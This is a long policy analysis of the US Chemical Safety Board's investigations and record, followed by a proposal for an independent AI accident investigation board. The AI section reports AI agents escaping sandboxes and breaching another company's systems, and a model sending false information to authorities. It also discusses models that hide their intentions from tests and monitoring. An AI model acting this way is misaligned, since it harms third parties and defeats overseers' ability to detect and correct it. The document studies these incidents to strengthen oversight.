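The warnings came from BP's own leaders, auditors and engineers, and some concerned the equipment that failed. That makes the evidence against BP stronger than a few pessimistic memos, which investigators with 30,000 documents would find at any large refinery. Hindsight still makes such warnings look clearer than they were.

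The CSB also criticized OSHA, which had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, before the explosion. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals. During a 20-year period in which at least ten workers died, OSHA proposed $270,255 in penalties and collected $77,860. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, a record at the time.

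From 1995 until the explosion, federal OSHA carried out nine planned comprehensive process safety inspections in the industries it had targeted, none at an oil refinery. Britain inspected each of its nine refineries every year, spending 80 to 150 days of work at each. An OSHA official said the agency's only fully trained and experienced process safety team had three or four inspectors. The CSB repeatedly asked OSHA for details of how many inspectors it had and how they were trained, but OSHA had not provided them by the time the CSB published its report.

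These findings support the Senate's argument for a separate investigator. OSHA could list BP's violations, but publishing a report that blamed its own choice of inspections would have been much harder.

### A smaller accident at Shell's Monaca plant

On 4 June 2025, a furnace exploded at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026) reports that 15 employees had to evacuate but nobody was hurt. Shell put the property damage at about $95 million, enough to make the accident reportable.

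The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene, a raw material for plastic. Carbon deposits collect in a large pipe below each furnace, and in spring 2025 Shell began cleaning these pipes for the first time since the plant opened in 2022. Workers isolated one furnace for the cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves. During the restart, a process control engineer who had never done the task opened both valves at once by mistake. Flammable gas flowed back from the rest of the process, where other furnaces were still running. Six minutes later, the gas reached the lit pilot flames.

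The engineer's screen had made the mistake easy to make. According to gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026), it showed three nearly identical valves with labels that differed only in the last digit, and it did not require the engineer to confirm the command.

Shell's hazard analysis had identified this backflow as a possible cause of a fatal explosion. The company relied on 11 safeguards against it, which all depended on people knowing and following the rules. The safeguards were not independent, so one poorly prepared person could defeat all 11 during Shell's first round of cleaning. The furnace's licensor had supplied engineered controls that could prevent backflow, but Shell had not set them up for this step.

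The CSB published its report on 16 September 2026, 15 months after the explosion, and made two recommendations for the plant. It recommended that Shell install an engineered control against backflow that works in every mode of operation. It also recommended that Shell search its hazard analysis for other serious scenarios that only procedures guard against, and find an engineered control or safer design for each. The board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists both recommendations as awaiting a response or the board's evaluation of one.

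Shell returned the furnace to service about seven months after the explosion, well before the board's report came out. The company may have made its own changes by then, but the board's final recommendations came too late to shape the repair. They are probably more useful to other plants with the same kind of furnace.

### How many recommendations recipients carry out

By November 2026, the Chemical Safety Board had issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent. This closure rate is higher than the success rate, though the two are often equated. According to the board's *Recommendation Statuses*, it can also close a recommendation because the recipient's action was unacceptable, the recipient never replied, or the recommendation no longer applies.

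An older breakdown, from 2017, separates these outcomes. The figures come from the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics*, with similar categories combined.

| Outcome by 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed after acceptable action, including alternatives and actions beyond the request | 523 | 66% |
| Closed as no longer applicable, reconsidered or superseded | 53 | 7% |
| Closed after unacceptable action or no response | 23 | 3% |
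| Open, with an acceptable plan | 52 | 7% |
| Open, awaiting a response or its evaluation | 120 | 15% |
| Open, with an unacceptable response | 17 | 2% |

Recipients had therefore carried out about two-thirds of all the recommendations to the board's satisfaction, and 87 percent of those it had closed. If the 87 percent rate still holds, they have now carried out roughly 77 percent of the total. That is a good record for an agency that cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations. The board also periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to check that they are still following them.

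The percentage counts every recommendation equally, regardless of the size of the change. After the caramel explosion at Louisville, the board asked a sugar supplier to add the decomposition hazard to its safety data sheets. It published the request in May 2026 and closed it as completed within months. But a 2003 request to strengthen the fire code, made after a fire at a Texas petroleum products plant, is still open, though the code's writers have a plan that the board accepts.

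A company can also ignore the board's recommendations. In April 2021, an explosion at Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and sent eight others to hospital. The board issued five recommendations in November 2023. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the company has carried out none of them and has not answered three letters. The most recent letter followed the company's guilty plea to a federal criminal charge over the explosion. The board could then only publicise the company's failure to respond, which it did in October 2026.

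### The rules that OSHA and the EPA have not changed

The board's recommendations are hardest to get adopted when they ask regulators to change their rules. Since its 2002 study, the board has wanted OSHA and the EPA to cover reactive hazards. Neither agency has acted, as board member Sylvia Johnson complains in a video described in Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board reissues call for stronger process safety management standards*.

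A more recent dispute concerns remote isolation valves, which let operators cut off the flow of chemicals from a safe distance. Without them, someone may have to go into the area of a fire to close a valve by hand. Poor isolation worsened three accidents in 2019: a tank fire in Deer Park, Texas, an explosion at a Philadelphia refinery, and another at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas. The Philadelphia accident caused an estimated $750 million in damage, and the refinery never reopened.

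In July 2024, the board asked the API, the EPA and OSHA for stronger requirements. The API revised its guidance in May 2026, changing "should" to "shall" in several clauses and adding requirements for tanks of flammable liquid. The board closed its recommendation to the API as acceptable on 10 July, according to Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026). The PSM standard requires operators to document that their equipment follows accepted good engineering practice, so the new wording may give OSHA inspectors something to cite, even though an API document is not a law.

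The EPA and OSHA each had to answer the board in writing by about 21 January 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reported in late November 2026 that both recommendations were still open. The API finished its revision in less than two years, partly because a trade association can revise a document without the public consultation and legal challenges that come with a federal rule. That difference does not explain 24 years without action on reactive chemicals. The 180-day clause requires an agency to explain a refusal but not to reconsider it.

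### Late reports and empty seats

In its early years, the Chemical Safety Board described an investigation as generally taking six to twelve months. Many have taken much longer.

| Accident | Final report | Months |
|---|---|---|
| BP Texas City, March 2005 | March 2007 | 24 |
| Yenkin-Majestic, April 2021 | November 2023 | 31 |
| Honeywell Geismar, October 2021 | May 2025 | 43 |
| Louisville, November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 |
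| Shell Monaca, June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 |

The Honeywell report also covers two later accidents at the same Louisiana plant, which explains some of the delay. Even so, operators of a plant with the same flaw could run it for years before reading what went wrong elsewhere. Urgent recommendations help when the board recognises a wider danger early, as it did at BP.

Poor management has caused some of the delays. In August 2012 the EPA's inspector general, who also audits the CSB, reported that the board should improve its recommendations process (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2012). A House committee then investigated the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, over slow investigations, staff departures and the treatment of whistleblowers. Members of both parties called on him to resign, and he left in March 2015.

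Vacancies then became the larger problem. From May 2020 until early 2022, the chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only member. She could still approve reports, but she had no colleagues to challenge the findings. Twenty-two labour, environmental, community and scientific groups wrote to her in July 2021 about their "growing concerns" over the agency's ability to do its job (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Recommendations for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, 2021).

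Two of the board's five seats are now filled, by Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson. A third member, Catherine Sandoval, resigned in July 2025. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* says her resignation left the agency without a quorum, but Owens and Johnson have continued to vote and issue reports. Their two votes closed the API recommendation. The reports on Louisville and Monaca also came out faster than several written when the board had more members, so a small board can still work quickly. However, one more departure would again leave a single person in charge.

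### The proposal to close the board

President Trump's budgets have repeatedly proposed abolishing the CSB. The 2026 request argued that the board "duplicates substantial capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA, and that because it cannot create or enforce the policies it recommends, this work belongs in agencies that can issue regulations. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* again asks for $0, this time to "streamline functions across government".

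The wording appeared in the board's own budget document, which is odd because the board's chair was publicly defending the agency. Joselow's *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency* quotes Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, who believes the White House imposed the wording. If he is right, the episode shows that the law's promise of budget independence does little to protect an agency the president wants to close.

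Investigations overlap somewhat, since after a serious accident OSHA, the EPA, the CSB and the company may all interview the same witnesses and want to examine the same broken valve. The administration is also right that a recommendation achieves nothing if regulators ignore it, and the dispute over reactive chemicals is a good example.

But the agencies use the same evidence for different purposes. OSHA generally has six months to issue a citation, and it settled with BP in September 2005. The board spent another 18 months tracing the causes to BP's budgets and directors and to OSHA's own inspections. At Louisville, the state fined the company, while the board explained the reaction, and its investigation led the sugar supplier to warn its customers. Moving investigators into OSHA or the EPA would give them a more direct route to new rules, but they would then be judging their employer.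 Both agencies have had the reactive-chemicals recommendations since 2002, so a lack of information does not explain their failure to act.

The chemical industry's main associations want to keep the board. The American Chemistry Council told Joselow that it values the CSB's work and wants it to continue, though it also praised the president's efforts to spend taxpayers' money wisely. The Chlorine Institute was "deeply concerned" and called for full funding or a comparable alternative. Their support is some evidence of the board's value, because the board criticises companies like their members. Companies may also prefer an investigator that cannot fine them, but that preference does not make the board's findings less useful.

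Owens argues that the board "more than pays for itself" by preventing accidents. The board costs about $14 million a year, so preventing one accident the size of Shell's roughly every seven years would cover its cost. This is plausible, but nobody can identify which accidents the board has prevented.

Congress has so far rejected every proposal to close the agency. For 2026, the House first offered $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. For 2027, the House bill provides $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. The full committee approved the bill in June, 35 to 27. The 2026 outcome suggests the final figure could be higher, but with a cut to $8 million the agency would probably lose staff and open fewer investigations.

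Congress had not settled the board's 2027 funding by August. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* reports that the House and Senate had by then passed different stopgap bills, one running to 4 December and the other to 11 December. The board was still operating in November, when it released a video on remote isolation.

The vacancies may become urgent sooner than the budget. Owens's and Johnson's terms both end in February 2027, and the 1990 law does not provide for members to stay on after their terms expire. The board expects to publish its Longview report that spring. Unless the president appoints someone and the Senate confirms them in time, the board may have no members to vote on the report.

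## Designing an independent investigator for AI accidents

No government body investigates frontier AI accidents the way the CSB investigates chemical accidents. After a serious incident, the developer investigates itself, and several public authorities can ask questions, mainly to find out whether it broke a law. A few older boards cover AI within their own industries. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated after an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But no board is responsible for investigating when a general-purpose model breaks into another company's computers, as one did in July 2026.

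### Who can investigate now

| Investigator | Can it compel evidence? | Can it punish? | Must it publish its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Only from its own staff and systems | No | No |
| California | The attorney general can subpoena records; the Office of Emergency Services only receives reports | Yes, the attorney general can sue for penalties | Only a yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
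| New York, from January 2027 | The attorney general can subpoena records | Yes, in the same way | Only a yearly report |
| European AI Office | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, through Commission fines | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes: documents, written answers and testimony | Yes, usually by suing for an order first | No, though its lawsuits and settlements are public |

The developer knows its model best and can start investigating within hours. The Frontier Model Forum expects the company's own technical, legal and security teams to lead the response, with outside specialists and government agencies helping in serious cases. But a company that leads the response also decides how much the public learns. In the July incident, an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI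 models. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, adds that Anthropic later disclosed similar escapes by its own models. Hugging Face published its account of the July incident first and OpenAI followed five days later, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the two accounts.

The European Commission's powers look the strongest on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses, but it has no duty to tell other developers what it found.

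In the United States, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it had begun the investigation that summer. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

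These demands could produce most of the evidence an accident investigator would want. But the FTC will use it to decide whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company whose unreleased model breaks into a website may not have misled any customer. The FTC can drop the case or settle it without explaining why the model did what it did.

The White House has also told companies to report incidents, but has not explained how it would enforce this. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that incidents involving Anthropic's models prompted the order. One test model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.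 Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that reporting and fixing such incidents "is not optional" for any AI company.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the Force's leaders, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Another leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, so he helps run the administration's AI policy while his agency investigates the companies.

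### Proposals for a separate board

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a separate investigator, the National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. The AI Incident Database, a private project, has catalogued roughly 1,600 failures since 2020, but it has no power to demand documents or question witnesses. Interest in a separate investigator grew after the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts, arguing that "luck is no substitute for the law", were calling for a new federal investigative agency.

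Congress now has a bill to create a cyber and AI review board, reported on 18 November after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The three frontier AI bills centre on a regulator instead. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give its regulator incident reports but no power to subpoena the records behind them, so the regulator would depend on whatever else the developer chose to provide.

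In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. In 2024 the board published a critical report on how hackers got into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, which suggests that NTSB-style investigation can work for software. But the board had no subpoena power and no statute of its own. In January 2025 the department dissolved it by memo while it was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a breach of American telephone companies. An AI board that rests on an executive order could be dissolved the same way.

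### Which incidents the board should investigate

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers and its process safety centre have published a checklist for anyone founding such a board, *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (AIChE/CCPS, 2014). The white paper draws on the CSB, the NTSB and bodies in Britain and India. It offers advice and does not test which kind of board works best, but nearly all of its questions also apply to AI.

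The white paper calls for clear criteria for choosing incidents. It suggests that a law might make inquiries compulsory only for certain severe consequences and leave the rest to the board's discretion. Compulsory inquiries stop the board from avoiding cases that would embarrass the government or a powerful company. Discretion lets the board choose the cases it can learn the most from, and spares a small staff from examining every accident that meets a definition. The CSB's experience supports a short compulsory list, since its law covers more accidents than it can investigate.

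For AI, the board could be required to investigate deaths and very large financial losses in which a frontier model played a part. It would choose which near misses to investigate, such as a model that escapes a test and reaches someone else's systems. The law should reserve some of the board's budget for near misses, because otherwise investigations of visible disasters would probably use all of it.

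The white paper also allows a board to study a group of similar incidents together, which would suit AI well. For example, a study of ten sandbox escapes at four companies could show whether they share a cause, and readers would find it harder to dismiss as one company's bad luck.

### Logs, model versions and training records

An accident at a chemical plant often destroys the equipment that investigators most want to see, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Investigators could run the copy hundreds of times under the same conditions and count how often it misbehaves. They could also change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a reactor that has been destroyed.

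A copy of the model is of limited use without activity logs, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it had and what it found on the websites it visited. In a 2025 proposal for analysing incidents involving AI agents, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan recommended that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

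It is harder to decide how long to keep logs. They can contain users' private conversations, and a large store of them is a target for thieves, which is a good reason to delete them quickly. But Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May, and the company discovered the incidents only in late September. Deleting logs after 90 days would have erased the record of that application before then. A reasonable compromise would be to keep logs of agents in internal tests for at least a year, since these contain little customer data, and to keep ordinary conversations for a shorter period.

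After an incident, the developer should have to preserve everything connected with it unchanged. The developer could still repair the live model, as long as it kept the old version. It should also have to keep training records, including what data it used, which behaviour it rewarded and who approved changes. Keeping all the training data would cost much more than keeping the weights, so a detailed record of the data's sources may have to do for older models.

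### Access to models and staff

The best option is for a board's investigators to work under supervision on the company's own computers. They would choose the tests and keep the results, and the model's weights would never leave the building. Asking the company to run the tests and send the results would cost little and also keep the weights secure, but the company would then control the evidence against itself. Taking a copy of the weights would give the board full independence, but it would also create one more place from which a foreign government could steal them.

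The board would also need power to subpoena documents and testimony, as the white paper recommends and the CSB already has. Logs may show that a model used someone's password, but only the staff can explain why the model had access to it, whether anyone objected, and how much time they had for testing before launch. The power should extend to cloud providers, contractors and business customers, who may hold logs that the developer lacks. Investigators could also question the model, but they should not treat its answers as testimony, because a model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the process that produced it.

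### Independence from regulators and the president

Placing investigators inside a regulator would save money and give them a direct route to new rules. The Commerce Department's CAISI already has technical staff and agreements to test models. But if a model that CAISI had tested caused an accident, investigators there would have to examine what their own colleagues had missed. AIChE/CCPS recommend that a board's reports, recommendations, budget and testimony be independent of any regulator or ministry.

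The white paper recommends a board with an odd number of members, at least five, who serve staggered five-year terms and are confirmed by a separate body such as a legislature. The CSB's statute includes nearly all of this, yet the board has three empty seats and the terms of its two remaining members are about to expire. The law creating an AI board should therefore let members stay until their successors arrive, and let senior staff publish a finished report if no members are left.

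In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, so a clause like the one in the CSB's law may no longer stop a president from firing the board's members. Congress can still set the board's existence, duties and publication deadlines in statute. It could also fund the board with a levy on the largest developers, which would avoid the yearly fight over whether to close it. The levy would give those companies a reason to lobby for a smaller one, but they would probably lobby over the budget anyway.

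### Keeping findings out of court

Engineers will speak more freely if their employer cannot lose a lawsuit because of what they say. The law governing the CSB keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits. The AIChE/CCPS white paper proposes keeping findings out of regulatory enforcement as well, partly because a small staff could otherwise spend its time answering courts and lawyers. It also suggests shielding companies from private claims based on information that only the investigation revealed.

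That last protection goes too far for AI. Someone injured by a chemical explosion can usually find witnesses and damaged equipment, but a person harmed by an AI agent may have no evidence except the developer's logs. A company should not be able to withhold those logs by giving them to a board. The law should protect the board's conclusions and its interviews with staff, but leave the original records available to courts and regulators.

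The FTC case shows why interviews need this protection. Anthropic published an account of its models' misbehaviour on 9 October, and the FTC demanded its records five days later. The disclosure did not cause the investigation, which was already under way, but a lawyer at another company would probably still conclude that the next public account should be shorter.

### What to publish and what to withhold

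A full public report helps every developer whose system has the same weakness, and lets outsiders judge whether the board did its job. But attackers could also use it to repeat the incident. Keeping the whole report secret would avoid that, but the public would have to trust that someone had learned from the incident.

The American government already has an independent safety board for secret sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. According to the white paper, it investigates and audits safety at nuclear weapons facilities and makes recommendations to the president and the energy secretary. An AI board could similarly put dangerous details in a confidential annex for regulators and for other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The public report would still give the causes, the failed safeguards and the recommendations. The company could correct errors and point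 out sensitive passages before publication, but only the board would decide what to remove.

### Finding people to do the work

The white paper recommends permanent staff with long experience, plus specialists borrowed for knowledge that a board will rarely need twice. For AI, the permanent staff would include machine-learning engineers, computer forensics specialists, and people who study how staff work under pressure. Recruiting them would be difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the few companies that a board would investigate, which pay far more than a government does.

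India's Oil Industry Safety Directorate staffs itself with a small group of experts on loan from industry. An AI investigation board that did the same would quickly gain current knowledge. But an engineer on loan from an AI company would be investigating either their employer or a competitor, whose secrets they could learn. Universities, national laboratories and non-profit testing groups would be safer sources of staff, even if their people have less experience of training the largest models.

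The cost of an AI accident investigator would be modest. The CSB spends about $14 million a year and sends out six or seven teams, which is roughly $2.2 million per team. If an AI investigation cost twice as much because of salaries and computing time, five a year would cost about $22 million.

AI inquiries would also have to be much faster than the CSB's. Even its quick report on Shell's furnace took 15 months, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period. An AI board should publish the basic facts within about 30 days and issue urgent recommendations as soon as it understands a danger that other companies may share. The full report could follow within six months. It would sometimes be incomplete, but it would be more useful than a thorough report on a model that nobody uses any more.

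### Who must answer the recommendations

AIChE/CCPS expect a board to rely on persuasion. It would send each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, track the result, and accept an alternative that achieves a similar improvement. This lets a company use a better solution if it knows one, but it also lets a company ignore the recommendation, as one Ohio resin maker has done with the CSB's.

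The law should require regulators and large developers to respond publicly to a recommendation from the board within about 90 days, by accepting it, proposing an alternative or refusing with reasons. Many responses would be bland, and the duty would not force anyone to change a model. But a company that falsely claimed to have made a change would risk breaking SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, or the FTC's rules on deception, so the board would not need to fine anyone itself.

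### The Binance theft as a test

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) relays the company's account of a months-long intrusion, in which a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who managed its wallets. Unauthorised withdrawals then went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

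The white paper would give a board a much smaller role once the authorities decide that an incident was a crime. This would be a mistake for AI, because criminals and hostile governments are among the main dangers. After a theft, for example, the police try to identify the thieves and recover the money, while a board would investigate why the defences failed and who else has the same weakness. The CSB's report on West, Texas, examined the explosion without determining what had started the fire. Federal fire investigators later concluded that the fire was deliberate.

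| Question | Evidence | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | The tampered download and the messages about the job | The engineers, Binance and the download's publisher |
| What could the AI tool reach? | Its permissions and the record of who approved them | Binance |
| What did the attackers ask it to do, and did it refuse anything? | Prompts, replies and a log of its actions | Binance, and the model's supplier if that was another company |
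| Would the same model obey again? | The exact model version and its standing instructions | The model's supplier |
| Why did nobody stop the withdrawals sooner? | Alarms, staff messages and shift records | Binance |

Some of this evidence may already be hard to recover. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the exchange rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. Any security team would do the same to keep the thieves out, but rebuilding can erase evidence if the company has no duty to copy the old systems first.

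Investigators would need the logs to determine whether AI caused the theft. If the tool only passed along requests that the stolen accounts could have made without it, the attackers used it much as they would have used a stolen key, and the remedy is to limit what one account can reach. If the model followed suspicious instructions that a careful employee would have questioned, its behaviour contributed, and its supplier should receive a recommendation too. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", the habit of letting an AI write software from a loose description. If that is right, a board would have to examine how the engineers installed and checked their software, as well as the tool itself.

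The public evidence suggests that the attackers targeted the tool and then used it in the attack, and it shows no sign so far that the model malfunctioned. The tool still counts as a contributing cause if the attackers would have failed, or needed much longer, without it. However, almost all the accounts trace back to Binance, which has an interest in portraying the attackers as ingenious.

A board that investigated only frontier developers would have no authority in this case, because Binance runs an exchange and does not train frontier models. A trigger based on large losses involving an AI system would cover it. But much of the evidence is outside the United States, where an American subpoena may have little force. For air crashes, an international agreement lets the country where a plane was built join an inquiry elsewhere. AI has no such agreement, so a board would have to negotiate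 access country by country.

### If the first catastrophe is irreversible

An accident investigation is useful only if people survive to apply its lessons. The chemical industry could learn from Bhopal because the disaster ended. If an AI system helped to start a deadly pandemic or permanently escaped human control, a report 15 months later would be worthless. An investigator therefore cannot replace testing, safeguards and limits before release.

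This objection is much weaker against investigating near misses, which can be far more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. In a million attempts, all three would fail together once on average, and exactly two would fail about 297 times. Each of those near misses would be a chance to find and repair a weak safeguard. Warnings of this kind came before the chemical accidents at Texas City, where there had been earlier releases from the stack, and at Buncefield, where a gauge had been sticking.

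The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, but they involved abilities that a model would need to do much greater damage. OpenAI's agent got out of a closed environment and into another organisation's computers. Anthropic's model gave false information to public authorities, and Anthropic took weeks or months to notice. A board could investigate why the monitoring missed this for so long and whether other companies' monitoring would have caught it sooner.

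The calculation fails if one cause can defeat every safeguard at once, as the flood did at Crosby. A model capable enough to recognise tests and hide its intentions might behave well until it does serious harm, leaving no near misses to study. Developers could also make this more likely by penalising only the misbehaviour they detect, which could train models not to get caught. Some of the misbehaviour that remains will then be the kind they can't detect, and a falling number of reported incidents would be as misleading as BP's falling injury rate.

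This uncertainty is a reason to start soon. People can often discover and trace misbehavior in present models, but this may not remain true. A board should also investigate how each incident came to light. If a developer found one only by luck, others have probably gone unnoticed.

### Whether companies would ignore it

The CSB's record gives this objection some support. Recipients carry out most of its recommendations, but OSHA and the EPA have still not acted on reactive chemicals. A board can expect much more cooperation on cheap, specific changes than on changes that are expensive or need a new rule.

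If the board could fine companies, witnesses would probably be less candid and the board would probably look for violations instead of causes. The CSB's design is meant to avoid both risks. Other authorities can already punish companies. If a report showed that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, California's attorney general could obtain the company's records and sue over the same facts without using the board's conclusions.

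An AI board would also have fewer companies to track. The CSB sends recommendations to refineries, food plants and small family firms, many of them unknown to the public. Perhaps half a dozen companies train the largest models, and they depend on business customers, insurers and governments that would read a public refusal. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. If companies still refused a recommendation, a regulator would need the power to turn the board's finding into an order, and a deadline for deciding whether to use that power.

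## Whether the chemical rules have reduced accidents

Accidents at plants under the RMP rule have become less common, but nobody has established how much of the decline the rule caused. The cause matters now because the EPA cites the decline as a reason to loosen the rule.

### Accident counts since 2014

According to the EPA's February 2026 proposal, reportable accidents, meaning those serious enough to be included in a plant's five-year accident history, fell from 147 among 12,396 plants in 2014 to 81 among 11,510 plants in 2023. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026), written for twelve environmental, health and community groups that oppose the proposal, gives a second count from the April 2026 version of the EPA's database.

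| Year | EPA's count | Earthjustice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 147 | 204 |
| 2015 | 149 | 204 |
| 2016 | 129 | 158 |
| 2017 | 111 | 152 |
| 2018 | 105 | 152 |
| 2019 | 119 | 160 |
| 2020 | 85 | 110 |
| 2021 | 86 | 120 |
| 2022 | 83 | 120 |
| 2023 | 81 | 123 |

Earthjustice argues that the EPA missed 408 accidents because it used old copies of the database. Late reports probably explain only a small part of the difference. Even for 2014, the EPA's count is 28 percent lower than Earthjustice's, and plants had years to report those accidents. Earthjustice seems to have counted every release in the database, including harmless ones, while the EPA counted only those that met its reporting test. If this difference in counting explains the average gap of about 26 percent from 2014 to 2019, the EPA's figure for 2023 should be about 91 instead of 81.

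The EPA's count falls by 45 percent and Earthjustice's by 40 percent. Earthjustice's totals imply about 230 incidents a year from 2011 to 2013, nearly twice the figure for 2023. Earthjustice nevertheless calls the level "relatively constant", partly because it finds an average of 182 incidents a year both for 2011–2020 and for 2004–2025. But the first period lies inside the second, and averages over such long periods can hide a trend.

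Releases at RMP plants still do considerable harm. By Earthjustice's tally, they killed 113 people from 2004 to 2025, or about five a year. They also injured 20,150 people or sent them for medical treatment, forced 764,019 to evacuate or shelter indoors, and caused $6.74 billion in property damage. The 11 deaths at Longview will not appear in these figures, because the tank there held a chemical that is not on the RMP list.

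According to the EPA, 580 plants had one reportable accident between 2014 and 2023, and 177 had more than one. Those 177 plants, about 1.5 percent of the total, had nearly half of the accidents.

### Other explanations for the decline

Some accidents are missing from the count. Plants have six months to report an accident. Earthjustice says the latest copy of the database the EPA used dates from 2023, so reports on some of that year's accidents were probably not yet due. News outlets have also reported at least 296 incidents at RMP plants since 2021 that were not in the database in January 2026. Some of these would have been too minor to report, but probably not all of them.

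If the plants that left the programme were typical, their departure explains little of the decline. At the 2014 accident rate, the smaller number of plants in 2023 would have had about 136 accidents, so departures account for only about 11 of the 66-accident drop. They would account for more if the most dangerous plants were the ones that left. The caramel plant in Louisville left in 2007 after cutting its ammonia stock, so the RMP figures could not include any later accident there.

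About half of the decline came between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut industrial production. Production later recovered, but accidents did not return to their earlier level, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. The EPA also ran an enforcement campaign on chemical accidents from 2017 to 2025, and concluded 237 cases in 2025. If inspections and penalties caused the decline, that would support enforcing the existing rule, but not necessarily adding to it.

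The decline also began before most of these explanations could apply. Accidents averaged about 184 a year in 2004–2008, 128 in 2014–2018 and 91 in 2019–2023, according to the EPA. Throughout those years, the RMP rule, the PSM standard and insurers' requirements were all in force, and plants were steadily replacing old equipment. Because the RMP rule took effect nationwide in 1999, there is no comparison group of similar plants without it.

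### What researchers have found

The first risk management plans gave researchers their best early data. Paul Kleindorfer, Michael Elliott and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania worked with the EPA to analyse the accident histories of about 15,000 plants, covering roughly the second half of the 1990s. Their results, published in 2003, showed that more than nine in ten plants had reported no accidents in five years. The rest had reported about 1,900 accidents, which killed more than 30 workers. Accidents were more common at larger plants and at plants with more chemicals or more dangerous ones.

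In 2004 Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues linked the same histories to census data. Larger and more hazardous plants tended to be in counties with larger Black populations, and plants in those counties had more accidents even after the researchers controlled for plant size and chemicals. This result can help inspectors decide where to go first.

The first filings mostly describe the years before plants had to comply, so none of this tests the rule. The filings could have served as a baseline for a later comparison, but a simple before-and-after study would be open to the same rival explanations as the EPA's count. Comparing covered plants with uncovered ones would also be misleading. The rule covers plants with more dangerous chemicals, so those plants would probably have more accidents even if the rule worked well.

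The EPA came closer to a real test with New Jersey, where a state programme requires plants to study safer technology. In 2019 the agency found that accident rates in places with such programmes were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. It withdrew that conclusion in 2022 because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries.

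The later position was right. Suppose New Jersey would average one accident a year without its law and one every two years with it, or 5 and 2.5 over five years. Even if the law did nothing, about a quarter of five-year periods would have three accidents or fewer by chance. Five years of data could therefore easily hide a real halving of accidents, or make a useless law look effective.

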